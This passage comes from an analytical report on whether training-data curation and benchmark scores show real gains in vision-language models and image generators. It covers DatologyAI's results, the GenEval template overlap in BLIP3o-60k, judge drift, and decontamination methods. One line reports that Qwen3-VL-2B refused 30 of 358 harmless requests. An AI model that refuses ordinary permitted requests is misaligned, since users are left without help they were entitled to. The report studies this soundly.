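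BLINK provides better evidence of transfer. Many of its questions require comparing several images, while the training data had only one image per example. Accuracy on visual correspondence, where the model sees a point in one picture and picks the matching point from four in another, rose by 11.8 points, from 27.1% to 39.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the baseline could barely do the task, and the curated model learned some of it without any multi-image practice. The largest gain, 18.3 points, came on relative depth, which doesn't require multi-image skills because the model compares two points marked in a single picture.

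Across DatBench, the average gain was 11.3 points, or 5.6 excluding grounding, and all nine categories improved. This is a useful second measurement but not another held-out result, because DatBench draws its questions from more than 30 existing benchmarks. DatologyAI also built the suite itself.

### Model size and context length

DatologyAI repeated the comparison with smaller and larger models, and with longer contexts (more tokens per training sequence). The overall gain was similar each time, between 10.3 and 14.0 points, but its makeup varied more. The following breakdown of the company's scores gives average gains in percentage points.

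| Model size | Context | Grounding (4 targeted tests) | Other targeted (7) | Spatial (3 held-out tests) | Other held-out (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,000 | +32.0 | +6.0 | +23.4 | +3.4 |
| 2 billion | 4,000 | +33.9 | +4.8 | +17.2 | +2.3 |
| 4 billion | 4,000 | +45.7 | +4.8 | +13.4 | +3.7 |
| 2 billion | 8,000 | +36.9 | +1.1 | +13.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 billion | 16,000 | +47.1 | +1.2 | +12.9 | +0.5 |

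With the standard context, between half and three-quarters of the targeted gain carried over to held-out benchmarks across model sizes, excluding grounding and spatial questions. The 4-billion-parameter model retained the largest share, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a larger model on the data.

With longer contexts, most of the gain outside grounding and spatial questions disappeared. At 8,000 tokens, all of the remaining gain on the seven other targeted tests came from RealWorldQA. The curated model's score on PixMo Points fell from 19.5 to 2.3, and at 16,000 tokens its brand-identification score was 2.2 points below the baseline's. The overall gain, which the company describes as robust to context length, held up at 16,000 tokens mainly because the baseline got much worse at grounding.

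Fewer training updates may explain part of this. The company kept the total number of tokens constant, so if each update still used 512 sequences, doubling their length would halve the number of updates. Another possible explanation is that the company developed the pipeline at 4,000 tokens and some choices suit only that setting. The curated models had only two seeds at the longer lengths, but the changes on some tests are too large to be ordinary seed variance. The decline on DatBench is smaller, from 5.6 points without grounding to 3.1 at 8,000 tokens and 3.9 at 16,000.

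### The tie with Qwen3-VL-2B

Across all 20 tests, the curated 2-billion-parameter model trails Qwen3-VL-2B by 1.8 points. The two are tied at about 70.5% on the 11 targeted tests, so the gap comes from the 9 held-out tests, where the curated model trails by 3.9 points. The overall gap therefore understates how far the curated model trails on tests that didn't shape its data.

The held-out gap also varies by test type. The curated model leads by 1.7 points on the spatial tests and trails by 6.7 on the other six. The overall pattern holds for the larger models, where the curated 4-billion-parameter model trails Qwen3-VL-4B by 0.9 points on the targeted tests and 5.9 on the held-out ones.

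One would expect this if part of the targeted gain were benchmark-specific, but there are other explanations. Alibaba used about 87 times as much training computation and trained on multiple images, which should help on BLINK. Without BLINK, the held-out gap is 3.0 points. Both models start from the same language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and use a SigLIP2 image encoder, so differences in their starting components probably matter less than usual.

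The split between targeted and held-out tests also differs between DatologyAI and Alibaba. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the RefCOCO datasets and PixMo's pointing and counting annotations among Alibaba's training sources, so Qwen3-VL-2B was also trained on the targeted grounding tasks. The report gives scores for MMBench, OCRBench and BLINK but doesn't identify which benchmarks guided the choice of data. Qwen's lead on the held-out tests could partly reflect Alibaba's own benchmark tuning.

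Even the tie depends on who runs the evaluation. For Qwen3-VL-2B, Alibaba reports 63.9 on RealWorldQA and 88.4 on CountBench, while DatologyAI measured 55.4 and 80.4. If Alibaba's figures were used for nine tests that appear in both sets of results, excluding the RefCOCO family, Qwen would lead by 2.3 points on the targeted tests and 4.1 on the held-out ones. This isn't a better comparison, because the curated model might also score higher under Alibaba's procedure, but it shows that the difference between the two gaps is about as large as the effect of changing the evaluation method.

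Evaluation affects the comparison with InternVL3.5-2B even more. The curated model beats it by 9.9 points on average, leading by 19.0 on the targeted tests and trailing by 1.2 on the held-out ones. Most of the lead comes from the three RefCOCO tests, where DatologyAI measured only 21% to 27% for InternVL3.5-2B. *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports 85.5% to 91.6% for the model on the same three test sets. With those figures, the overall lead shrinks to about 0.1 points.

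InternVL3.5-2B's long answers suggest that it did poorly on RefCOCO because it often wrote something other than a bare box. It averaged between 121 and 151 tokens per question, while models that did well averaged about 22, enough for four coordinates and some punctuation. *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples* (2024) found a similar problem in two larger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B. Both wrote captions instead of boxes when given their default instructions, but produced boxes when the wording was more explicit.

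### Better localisation or better boxes?

The baseline's low grounding scores could have a related cause. If the baseline wasn't trained to write bounding boxes in the format the scorer requires, much of the 34-point grounding gain may come from learning that format rather than from better vision.

DatologyAI used several metrics to argue that the gain was not a scoring artefact. One checks whether the centre of the predicted box falls inside the correct region. The others use intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct if the IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The table gives averages over the three RefCOCO tests, in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

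| Metric | Baseline | Curated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre inside the correct region | 69.7 ± 12.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | +21.3 |
| IoU of at least 0.3 | 57.6 ± 17.0 | 85.9 ± 0.7 | +28.3 |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 41.0 ± 13.7 | 80.3 ± 1.0 | +39.3 |
| IoU of at least 0.7 | 14.6 ± 4.9 | 70.0 ± 0.9 | +55.4 |

The company argues that a scoring trick would raise only one metric, whereas all four rose, with the largest gain at the strictest threshold. This rules out some tricks, such as drawing very large boxes to cover the centre. But all four metrics are calculated from the same coordinates, so a model that writes the coordinates in the wrong format can fail on all four.

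Bounding-box coordinates can take several forms. *ExpVG* (2025) shows the same box in a 640 × 640 image as [32, 32, 320, 320] in pixels, [0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5] as fractions and [5, 5, 50, 50] as whole-number percentages. A collection that merges many datasets, as MAmmoTH-VL does, could easily contain more than one convention.

A mismatch between coordinate conventions can leave a box partly overlapping its object. For example, a model might give positions as fractions of a photograph padded to a square, while the scorer reads them as fractions of the original. In a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, an object that extends from 90 to 190 pixels below the top edge would then get a box from 127.5 to 202.5. If the left and right edges are correct, the box's centre still lies inside the object's box, and the IoU is 62.5/112.5, or 0.56. The answer passes the centre test and the IoU thresholds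 of 0.3 and 0.5 but fails at 0.7, even though the model located the object exactly.

This example is hypothetical, but it would produce the pattern in the table, with the largest gains at the strictest threshold. The baseline's instability also suggests a problem with the form of its answers. Its RefCOCO score fell from 44% with 2 billion parameters to 33% with 4 billion, and from 44% to 13% as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Larger models are usually better at finding objects, and three runs on the same data don't usually differ by tens of points. The baseline's answers were about as long as the curated model's, so it was probably writing boxes that were badly placed or badly shaped.

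Seed variance alone can't explain the difference. Given the mean and standard deviation in the table, the best of the three baseline runs could have placed the centre correctly in at most 84% of cases, 7 points below the curated average. Some of this lead may come from better localisation, and a model that reliably returns tight boxes is more useful in any case. But the benchmark can't distinguish better localisation from learning how to describe an object's position.

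Giving both models the same brief training on boxes in the required format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions, would help separate them.

The grounding problem also inflates DatologyAI's reliability claim. The company reports that curation reduced the average standard deviation between seeds on DatBench by 67%, from 2.47 to 0.82 points. Most of that drop comes from grounding, where the baseline's standard deviation was 14.2 points. For the other eight categories, the reduction was about 28%, from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

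### Open-ended questions

The study also includes questions that belong to no benchmark. AI agents chose images, wrote about 1,100 prompts, collected the models' answers and sorted the results. Staff then manually verified every claim the company published about the results. This test is closer to real use than another multiple-choice test, but the company acknowledges that agents may choose prompts that are easy for other AI models to judge.

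The evidence of improvement is clearest for recognition. On 67 questions about car makes, bird species, the character on a cake and the like, the curated model gave a better answer than the baseline 44 times and never a worse one. If the questions were a fair sample, a result this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also consistent with the held-out gain in brand identification.

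The evidence that the curated model is more honest is much weaker. It comes from 15 questions about things that were not in the picture. When asked about a clock in a photograph of people flying kites, for example, the baseline gave the time as 10:10, the time usually shown in watch advertisements. The curated model did better on 7 of the 15 questions, worse on 4 and equally well on 4. If the two models were equally honest, there would still be about a 27% chance of the curated one doing better on at least 7 of the 11 questions where they differed. The company calls the sample thin but still lists honesty among its main findings.

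DatologyAI compared the lengths of the curated model's and Qwen3-VL-2B's answers on 289 questions where the two gave essentially the same answer. The curated model's median answer was 75 characters long, and Qwen's was 364. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, and many users would prefer them to paragraphs of detail they didn't request. But the answer machine was brief too, so brevity alone is poor evidence of better conversation.

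Qwen3-VL-2B also refused 30 of 358 harmless or ordinary requests with the same stock sentence. The curated model answered five of those 30 correctly.

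## GenEval: training images that copy the test's prompt templates

DatologyAI's grounding scores don't show whether its model got better at finding objects or only learned to write boxes in the format the scorer requires. Image generators raise a similar question when their training prompts resemble the test's. Every prompt in GenEval, a popular test of whether a picture matches its prompt, follows one of six short templates. In 2025, researchers found about 7,000 near copies of those templates in a public training set called BLIP3o-60k. By then GenEval's automatic judge was also failing many correct pictures, so training on the near copies could raise a model's score while the judge's errors lowered it.

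### Six templates and an object detector

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) designed *GenEval* to replace costly human judges with software. They filled the templates with colours, numbers from two to four, positions, and the names of COCO's 80 object types. The model under test generates four images for each prompt. The last column of the table gives the percentage score of IF-XL, the best model they tested.

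| Task | Example | Prompts | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | a photo of a backpack | 80 | 97 |
| Two objects | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork | 99 | 74 |
| Counting | a photo of three apples | 80 | 66 |
| Colour | a photo of a blue carrot | 94 | 81 |
| Position | a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza | 100 | 13 |
| Two colours | a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog | 100 | 35 |
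| Average of the six tasks | | | 61 |

GenEval checks images with an object detector trained on COCO photographs. The detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and GenEval counts the boxes or compares the positions of their centres. To check colours, it crops the image to the object, turns the background grey and uses CLIP to find the closest colour name. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

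Ghosh and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's on 1,200 images. The judge agreed with people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The researchers already knew that it was unreliable on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. It was also stricter than people, who gave IF-XL a score of 72%, 11 points higher than the judge's.

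### The 7,000 pairs in BLIP3o-60k

*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that both answer questions about images and generate new ones. After pretraining on tens of millions of captioned images, the models were still weak at human gestures, common objects, landmarks and simple text. The team had GPT-4o produce roughly 10,000 prompt-image pairs for each weakness and added prompts from two other collections. They fine-tuned the models on the resulting set of about 60,000 pairs and released it as BLIP3o-60k. Their description of the dataset doesn't mention GenEval.

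*Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7,000 of the pairs nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. Whether this is contamination or targeting depends on the task. The counting template allows only 240 prompts (80 objects and three numbers), and GenEval uses 80 of them, so a third of counting prompts written at random from the template would be actual test prompts. The position template allows more than 25,000 prompts, of which GenEval uses 100, so a random prompt would almost never match one.

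To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Harmon-1.5B, a small model from another team, with and without the 7,000 pairs. They also tried their own method, which uses no captions. The part of the model that interprets images turns an image into a numerical summary, and the method trains the model to redraw the image from that summary. DPG-Bench, the second test in the table, uses long, detailed prompts.

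| Further training of Harmon-1.5B | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Captioned images from Midjourney | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| BLIP3o-60k | 84.95 | 85.19 |
| BLIP3o-60k without the 7,000 pairs | 80.88 | 85.24 |
| BLIP3o-60k, images only | 85.21 | 86.50 |
| BLIP3o-60k without the 7,000 pairs, images only | 84.76 | 86.37 |

Removing the pairs lowered the GenEval score by 4.07 points, a third of what fine-tuning had added, but did not lower the DPG-Bench score. Xie and colleagues conclude that the pairs raised GenEval scores without improving image generation in general. The rest of the dataset produced the other two-thirds of the GenEval gain and the whole gain on DPG-Bench, so BLIP3o-60k is useful even without the pairs.

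The experiment isolates the effect of the pairs fairly well, because the model and the number of training steps stayed the same. Xie and colleagues didn't replace the removed pairs, so the second training set was 12% smaller, but a general shortage of data should have lowered the DPG-Bench score too. The images alone can't explain much of the loss, because training without captions lost only 0.45 points, so it was the pairing of template prompts with matching pictures that mattered.

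The four points may still reflect a real improvement. The 7,000 pairs are also the examples that most directly teach a model to put a toothbrush below a pizza, a skill DPG-Bench may not measure. Short prompts are themselves hard for some models. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people judged pictures made from GenEval's prompts, and expanding the prompts into detailed descriptions raised Flux.1-dev's accuracy from 73.1% to 95.3%. Training on short prompts could similarly produce pictures that people accept as correct, but it would help little for users whose software already expands their prompts.

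The result also rests on one training run per dataset. Ghosh and colleagues put the standard deviation of a GenEval score at about one point across random seeds, so a four-point difference is unlikely to come from chance in generating the images. The one-point figure doesn't include variation between training runs.

Xie and colleagues also did not retrain BLIP3-o without the pairs, so how much it benefited from them is unknown. Their comparison with GPT-4o, which had made BLIP3-o's fine-tuning images, gives a hint that the benefit was substantial. BLIP3-o scored 83 on GenEval and GPT-4o scored 84. BLIP3-o did better on position prompts, by 86 to 74, but worse on DPG-Bench, by 80.7 to 86.2. Training on the templates would explain this pattern, but so would a detector that has more trouble with GPT-4o's images.

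Xie and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, kept BLIP3o-60k out of their main experiments for fairness. But the GenEval score of 90 in their abstract comes from a model they first fine-tuned on BLIP3o-60k. Their best score without GPT-4o's images was 86.

### BLIP3-o against Janus Pro

Chen and colleagues compared the larger version of BLIP3-o, with 8 billion parameters, to Janus Pro, which has 7 billion. BLIP3-o led 84 to 80 on GenEval but trailed 81.6 to 84.2 on DPG-Bench. DPG-Bench also uses an AI model as judge, which they considered unreliable, so they asked people to judge the images.

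Annotators saw the two models' pictures side by side for about 1,000 DPG-Bench prompts and chose which was more appealing and which better matched the text. Two rounds of judging produced about 3,000 judgements for each criterion. Annotators preferred BLIP3-o on both, with p-values of about 0.000005 for appeal and 0.00001 for matching the text.

Such small p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't mean the preference was strong. With 3,000 independent judgements, a split of 54 to 46 would produce them. The judgements weren't fully independent, because several concerned the same pair of pictures. Some annotators may also have picked the prettier picture when asked about the text.

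So even on DPG-Bench's own prompts, people preferred BLIP3-o, as GenEval's ranking of the two models would predict and DPG-Bench's would not. This supports the claim that BLIP3-o is the better generator. It is little evidence of the size of BLIP3-o's GenEval lead, because Chen and colleagues checked only the automatic score that was unfavourable to their model, and nobody in the study judged pictures made from GenEval's prompts. A four-point loss like Harmon's would erase that lead.

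The study also weakens the evidence against the 7,000 pairs. Xie and colleagues used the flat DPG-Bench score to argue that the pairs did not improve general ability. If DPG-Bench can misorder two models that are 2.6 points apart, it could easily miss a small real improvement.

### A judge from 2022

Kamath and colleagues call the second problem benchmark drift. A benchmark's automatic evaluator stays the same while the generated images change, and its scores agree less with human judgments. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. Newer generators depict tables in other ways, and the detector misidentified one as a bench.

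To measure the drift, the team collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators, with three people judging each picture. The table lists the generators roughly from oldest to newest, with scores in per cent for the original short prompts. The gap is the human score minus the detector's, apart from rounding.

| Generator | Detector | People | Gap | Gap if the detector always erred on 12% |
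|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 10.3 |

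The detector ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, but people rank it first. Papers that use GenEval often report improvements of two or three points, which are much smaller than these gaps.

Not all of the widening gap requires drift, however. Suppose the detector wrongly fails 12% of correct pictures and wrongly passes 12% of incorrect ones, for every generator. If people accept a share h of the pictures, the gap is

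gap = 0.12h − 0.12(1 − h) = 0.12(2h − 1)

The two kinds of error cancel when half the pictures are correct. As generators improve, there are fewer bad pictures to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake, so the gap grows even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. In the last column, this effect alone reproduces the gaps for six of the eight generators to within about two points. The 12% figure is fitted to the data, but it agrees with the accuracy that Ghosh and colleagues measured in 2023. Only Flux.1-dev and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image have clearly larger gaps, and they are the best evidence in the table that the detector makes more mistakes on newer pictures.

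Kamath and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of drift with a different kind of judge, a VLM that answers whether an image shows what the prompt describes. They tested three versions, released between August 2024 and September 2025. For each, they estimated the chance that it rates a correct picture above an incorrect one, a measure that doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. Each version did well on generators older than itself and worse on newer ones.

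Human scores also vary between studies. Kamath and colleagues found that people scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly lower than the detector did. Ghosh and colleagues, who asked people more detailed questions about each picture, had found that people scored the same generator seven points higher than the detector did. The trend across generators is therefore more reliable than the exact gap between human and detector scores for any one generator.

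Under either explanation, GenEval can measure little further improvement. With expanded prompts, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the pictures from the four newest generators, while the detector accepted 79.6% to 87.2%. Most of the gap between the official score and 100% therefore comes from the detector's errors.

An audit in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, May 2026) also suggests that GenEval's detector rejects some correct pictures. The paper describes a system that checks a generated picture against each requirement in the prompt, then edits or redraws it if something is missing. GenEval's detector failed 227 of the system's 2,212 pictures. GPT-5.5 rated 190 of these (84%) as satisfying the prompt, including all 19 failures on the one-object and two-object tasks. If those ratings are right, and every picture that passed deserved to, the system's score should have been about 98 rather than 90.

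That is an upper limit, since Mun and colleagues did not audit any images that passed, and the auditor was another AI model. They also audited only their own system's failures. Two rival methods had scored higher on GenEval, above 96, and the detector may have wrongly failed some of their images too.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, a similar but harder test. Its 800 prompts also come from templates, and they use 40 objects (half of them outside COCO), counts up to seven, and relations such as "behind" and "chasing". They measure a prompt's difficulty by counting its objects, numbers, attributes and relations, which they call atoms. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. The test has 100 prompts at each atom count from three to ten.

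The new judge, Soft-TIFA, puts one question per atom to an open VLM and records the probability p that the VLM gives to the right answer. There are two ways to average these over the N atoms of a prompt:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The first estimates the share of atoms that are right. The second is a proxy for whether the whole picture is right, since one very low probability pulls the score down. It matched people's judgments of which pictures were correct better than two established methods did.

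By human judgement, the best generator in December 2025 got 85% of atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts. That is close to the roughly 38% expected if each atom independently had an 85% chance of being right. Counting, spatial relations and verbs caused the most trouble.

Soft-TIFA overestimates how well generators do, whereas the old detector underestimated it, which makes old and new GenEval scores hard to compare. Soft-TIFA scored all eight generators higher than people did, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6 when people gave it 31.0. The geometric mean may be part of the reason. A picture with nine atoms at 0.95 and one at 0.10 is probably wrong, yet it scores 0.76.

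Automatic scores from 2026 need the same caution. Mun and colleagues report scores of 42.1 for FLUX.2-dev, a newer relative of Flux.1-dev, and 34.2 for the smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B. EPIC raised the smaller model's score to 71.5. Generating 32 images and keeping the best scored 41.6, although this method had beaten EPIC by six points on the original GenEval.

The 37-point gain may not carry over well to other tests. EPIC breaks a prompt into much the same pieces that GenEval 2 scores. On UniGenBench++, which uses more natural wording, EPIC raised mean accuracy only from 81.1% to 83.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. EPIC involved no training data, but the result suggests that GenEval 2 could become a target as easily as the original GenEval did.

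Recent image generators score about 90 on GenEval but still fail many harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts with strict, checkable requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. In October 2026 the best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met all the requirements on 23.9% of the tasks that the automatic judge could score.

### Errors in both directions

Training on GenEval's prompt templates can make a model's score overstate how well it handles ordinary requests. The score can also be too low, because the object detector that grades the images can mark as wrong what people would judge correct. These two errors don't necessarily cancel out, and they differ from model to model.

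Suppose one generator satisfies people on 93% of simple requests and another on 95%. With its 12% error rate, the detector would score them at about 83 and 84. If the first generator was also trained on images that copy the templates, and gained four points that don't carry over to other prompts, it would score 87 and rank first. Correcting only for the training would leave both scores too low, and correcting only for the detector's errors would leave the generators in the wrong order.

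A data team can also optimise for the judge's mistakes. In principle, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image could gain 17.7 points on GenEval just by drawing objects the way COCO photographs show them, without producing any more pictures that people accept. A team that kept whichever training set scored highest would tend to select for such pictures unintentionally, much as a language model drifts towards the errors of its reward model. This could explain some of the benefit of the 7,000 pairs, if they taught Harmon a plain style that the detector recognises easily.

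Xie and colleagues scored both versions of Harmon with the detector alone, so their results can't show whether the pictures got better or only became easier to recognise. Human judgements of the pictures would show the difference. If people also preferred the version trained on the pairs, part of the gain would be real, and tests on prompts with other objects and wording would show how far it extends. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), a paper on image generators that improve themselves, still scores GenEval with the old detector.

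## Checks that separate real gains from benchmark-specific ones

A search for copied test items could miss many of the 7,000 template pairs in BLIP3o-60k, because a training prompt can follow a GenEval template exactly without repeating any of the test's 553 prompts. Other checks also detect some kinds of false gain and miss others, so a data team needs several.

### Removing copied test items

Decontamination means searching the training data for test items and deleting them. With images this is harder than with text, because neither half of an item is good evidence on its own. Datasets often reuse a photograph with different questions, which are legitimate training examples. The question "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts. DatologyAI therefore normally deletes a training example only if both its image and its text match the tests. Its procedure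 has two stages:

1. An image model called DINOv2 converts every picture into a list of numbers. If a training picture's cosine similarity to any test picture is at least 0.95, the example goes on to the second stage.
2. The company joins each test question to its answer and splits the text into overlapping runs of four words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. It then calculates what share of those runs also occur in the training example. If the share is at least 0.8 for any test item, it deletes the example.

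The company calls this share containment:

C = |N(test) ∩ N(training)| / |N(test)|

N is the set of word runs in a text. The formula divides only by the number of runs in the test item, so a copied question and answer still score 1 even when paragraphs of other text surround them.

Suppose a test item reads "What is the title of this chart? Annual rainfall in Norway". Its 11 words form eight overlapping runs of four words. The table shows what would happen to four hypothetical training texts whose pictures had passed the first stage.

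| Training text | Shared runs | Containment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question and answer inside a longer text | 8 | 1.00 | delete |
| Same question, a sentence of reasoning, then the same answer | 5 | 0.63 | keep |
| Same question, but the answer is "Coal exports by year" | 4 | 0.50 | keep |
| "Which heading does the graph carry? Annual rainfall in Norway" | 1 | 0.13 | keep |

The second and fourth texts reveal the answer, but the standard thresholds would not catch them. The second is a realistic case, because many answers in MAmmoTH-VL include reasoning that AI models added. This problem affects longer questions less, since fewer of their runs span the boundary between question and answer.

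DatologyAI makes exceptions for some benchmarks. It tried text thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and had a language model check samples of the matches. It then lowered the threshold for two patterns it calls "fact dumps" and "instruction-template walls". Presumably, the first means training texts that list many facts about a test picture, and the second means tests whose long standard instructions outweigh the actual question. Some tests, including RefCOCO, PixMo Points and most spatial tests, have no useful text to compare, so the company compares only the pictures and raises the similarity threshold to 0.995. A cropped copy of a test photograph might not reach that threshold.

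The company compared its training data with 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the data, which would be about 19,000 examples in a collection of ten million. Most of the matches were with VQA v2 and MathVista. Even this small share could have mattered, since the winning DCVLR entry moved one score by 17.7 percentage points with only about 1,000 examples. The remaining data may still contain copies, because a rule that misses paraphrases would also find few matches.

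DatologyAI acknowledges that it can't remove test items that the language model memorised before its visual training. This memorisation shouldn't favour either model in the company's main comparison, because the baseline and curated models start from the same language model. It could affect comparisons with models from other companies.

Data that resembles a test without copying it, such as Brown and colleagues' template questions for VSI-Bench, would pass even a perfect search for copies. Stricter thresholds wouldn't solve this, because they would also remove data the model needs, such as charts for a model that is supposed to read charts. Decontamination can show that a model probably hasn't seen the test items, but not how far its gains extend beyond them.

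### DatBench: fewer guesses, blind answers and faulty items

A team can also change the test so that shortcuts earn fewer points. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) describes how DatologyAI built its DatBench suite from 33 existing datasets, using the answers of 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters to decide what to change or remove.

Where possible, the company removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had a language model judge the free-form answers. On AI2D, the science-diagram test, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Guessing explains only a small part of that drop. A model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 77.5%, so removing the guesses would lower its score by 7.5 points, not 37. Options also help a model eliminate wrong answers and show it how specific the answer should be.

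However, the open version may be too harsh, because a question written for four options can have several reasonable answers without them, and the judge may reject some. Data teams learn more by comparing the gains in each format. If new training data raises the multiple-choice score but not the open one, the model has probably learned to choose between options.

Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without options. For these, DatologyAI rotates the options and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer in every rotation, so a model that always chooses option A scores zero.

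To find questions that don't need the image, the company gave all 27 models every question as text alone. It discarded an open question if any model answered correctly, but required more correct models for questions that were easier to guess. This removed over 70% of the questions in VQA v2. Some could be answered from common knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development, and others from what is typical in photographs, such as the colour of a toilet. A few needed only arithmetic.

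Each question had 27 chances to be answered, so the 70% is not any single blind model's score. The filter also misses answer patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself, so Brown and colleagues train a blind model on the test's text.

Removing guessable questions can introduce a new bias. If most models answer "white" when asked a toilet's color without seeing the image, the filter removes the questions about white toilets and keeps those about pink ones. A model that avoids the most common answer would then score better without making better use of the image, as happened with VQA-CP. Reporting scores on both the original and the filtered questions would help reveal this.

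DatologyAI looked for faulty items among the questions that all 27 models got wrong. It gave each question and its official answer to GPT-5.2, and discarded those that GPT-5.2 flagged as ambiguous, mislabelled or impossible to read at the available resolution. This removed 42.07% of the spatial questions, mainly because of poor resolution, 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 17.2% of ChartQA Pro, but less than 1% of grounding and general questions.

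This procedure can't find a wrong official answer if at least one model gave the same wrong answer. This makes it less useful for detecting contamination, because a model that has memorised the test would reproduce its mistakes and keep those items in the suite. The company acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may also have misclassified some valid but specialised questions as faulty.

In the last step, DatologyAI makes the suite faster to run by favouring questions that models with high overall scores tend to answer correctly and weaker models tend to miss. In document understanding, 40% of the questions preserved about 90% of the ability to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and the full suite runs 13 times faster on average. Because results on the chosen questions tend to match the overall ranking, a training set that improves an unusual skill while harming others might show less of a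 trade-off on DatBench than on the original tests. The faster suite also makes it easy to test many more recipes on the same questions.

### Repeated questions and close variants

A correct answer can be lucky or depend on the exact wording of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, measured both effects with 544 elementary questions, including one that asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

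Its strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. For a question that the model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One wrong answer in six lowers a question's result from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the four results, so one unreliable question can greatly lower it.

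The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. If the mistakes had been random, a model with 97% accuracy would have scored only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, on the strict measure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its shortfall came mostly from a few questions that it always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between tries.

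The comparison between originals and variants is the most useful part for data curation. A model that had memorised an item would answer the original correctly but might fail its variants. The 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' results did about equally well on both, as expected for newly written questions. Variants of an older benchmark such as DocVQA would better test whether data tuned to it had taught specific items. Variants won't detect practice with a type of question, though, because training on similar pictures of mugs would improve answers to both the original and its variants.

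Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to fix them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3.1 on vision. Better visual training data may therefore help with these errors more than longer reasoning does.

The scores don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. They also removed a family if fewer than three of four people had solved its original question. On the remaining originals, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try accuracy. The team didn't give people the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human score on the strict measure. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 short-answer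 questions about images, argues that researchers should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. That would avoid building a test around the weaknesses of a few models.

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its developers have probably fitted their data to the public set. Comparing the two scores won't reveal whether developers trained on thousands of new pictures of the same kind, because that raises both scores.

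### Rationing access to a test

Private test questions also become less reliable with repeated use, because every score a team receives reveals something about them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labeled each one at random, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as a holdout set to check the results.

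Their simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction, and by at least one standard deviation, in both halves. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass this test by luck. A classifier that combined 500 of them was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, but only 50% of the time on new data.

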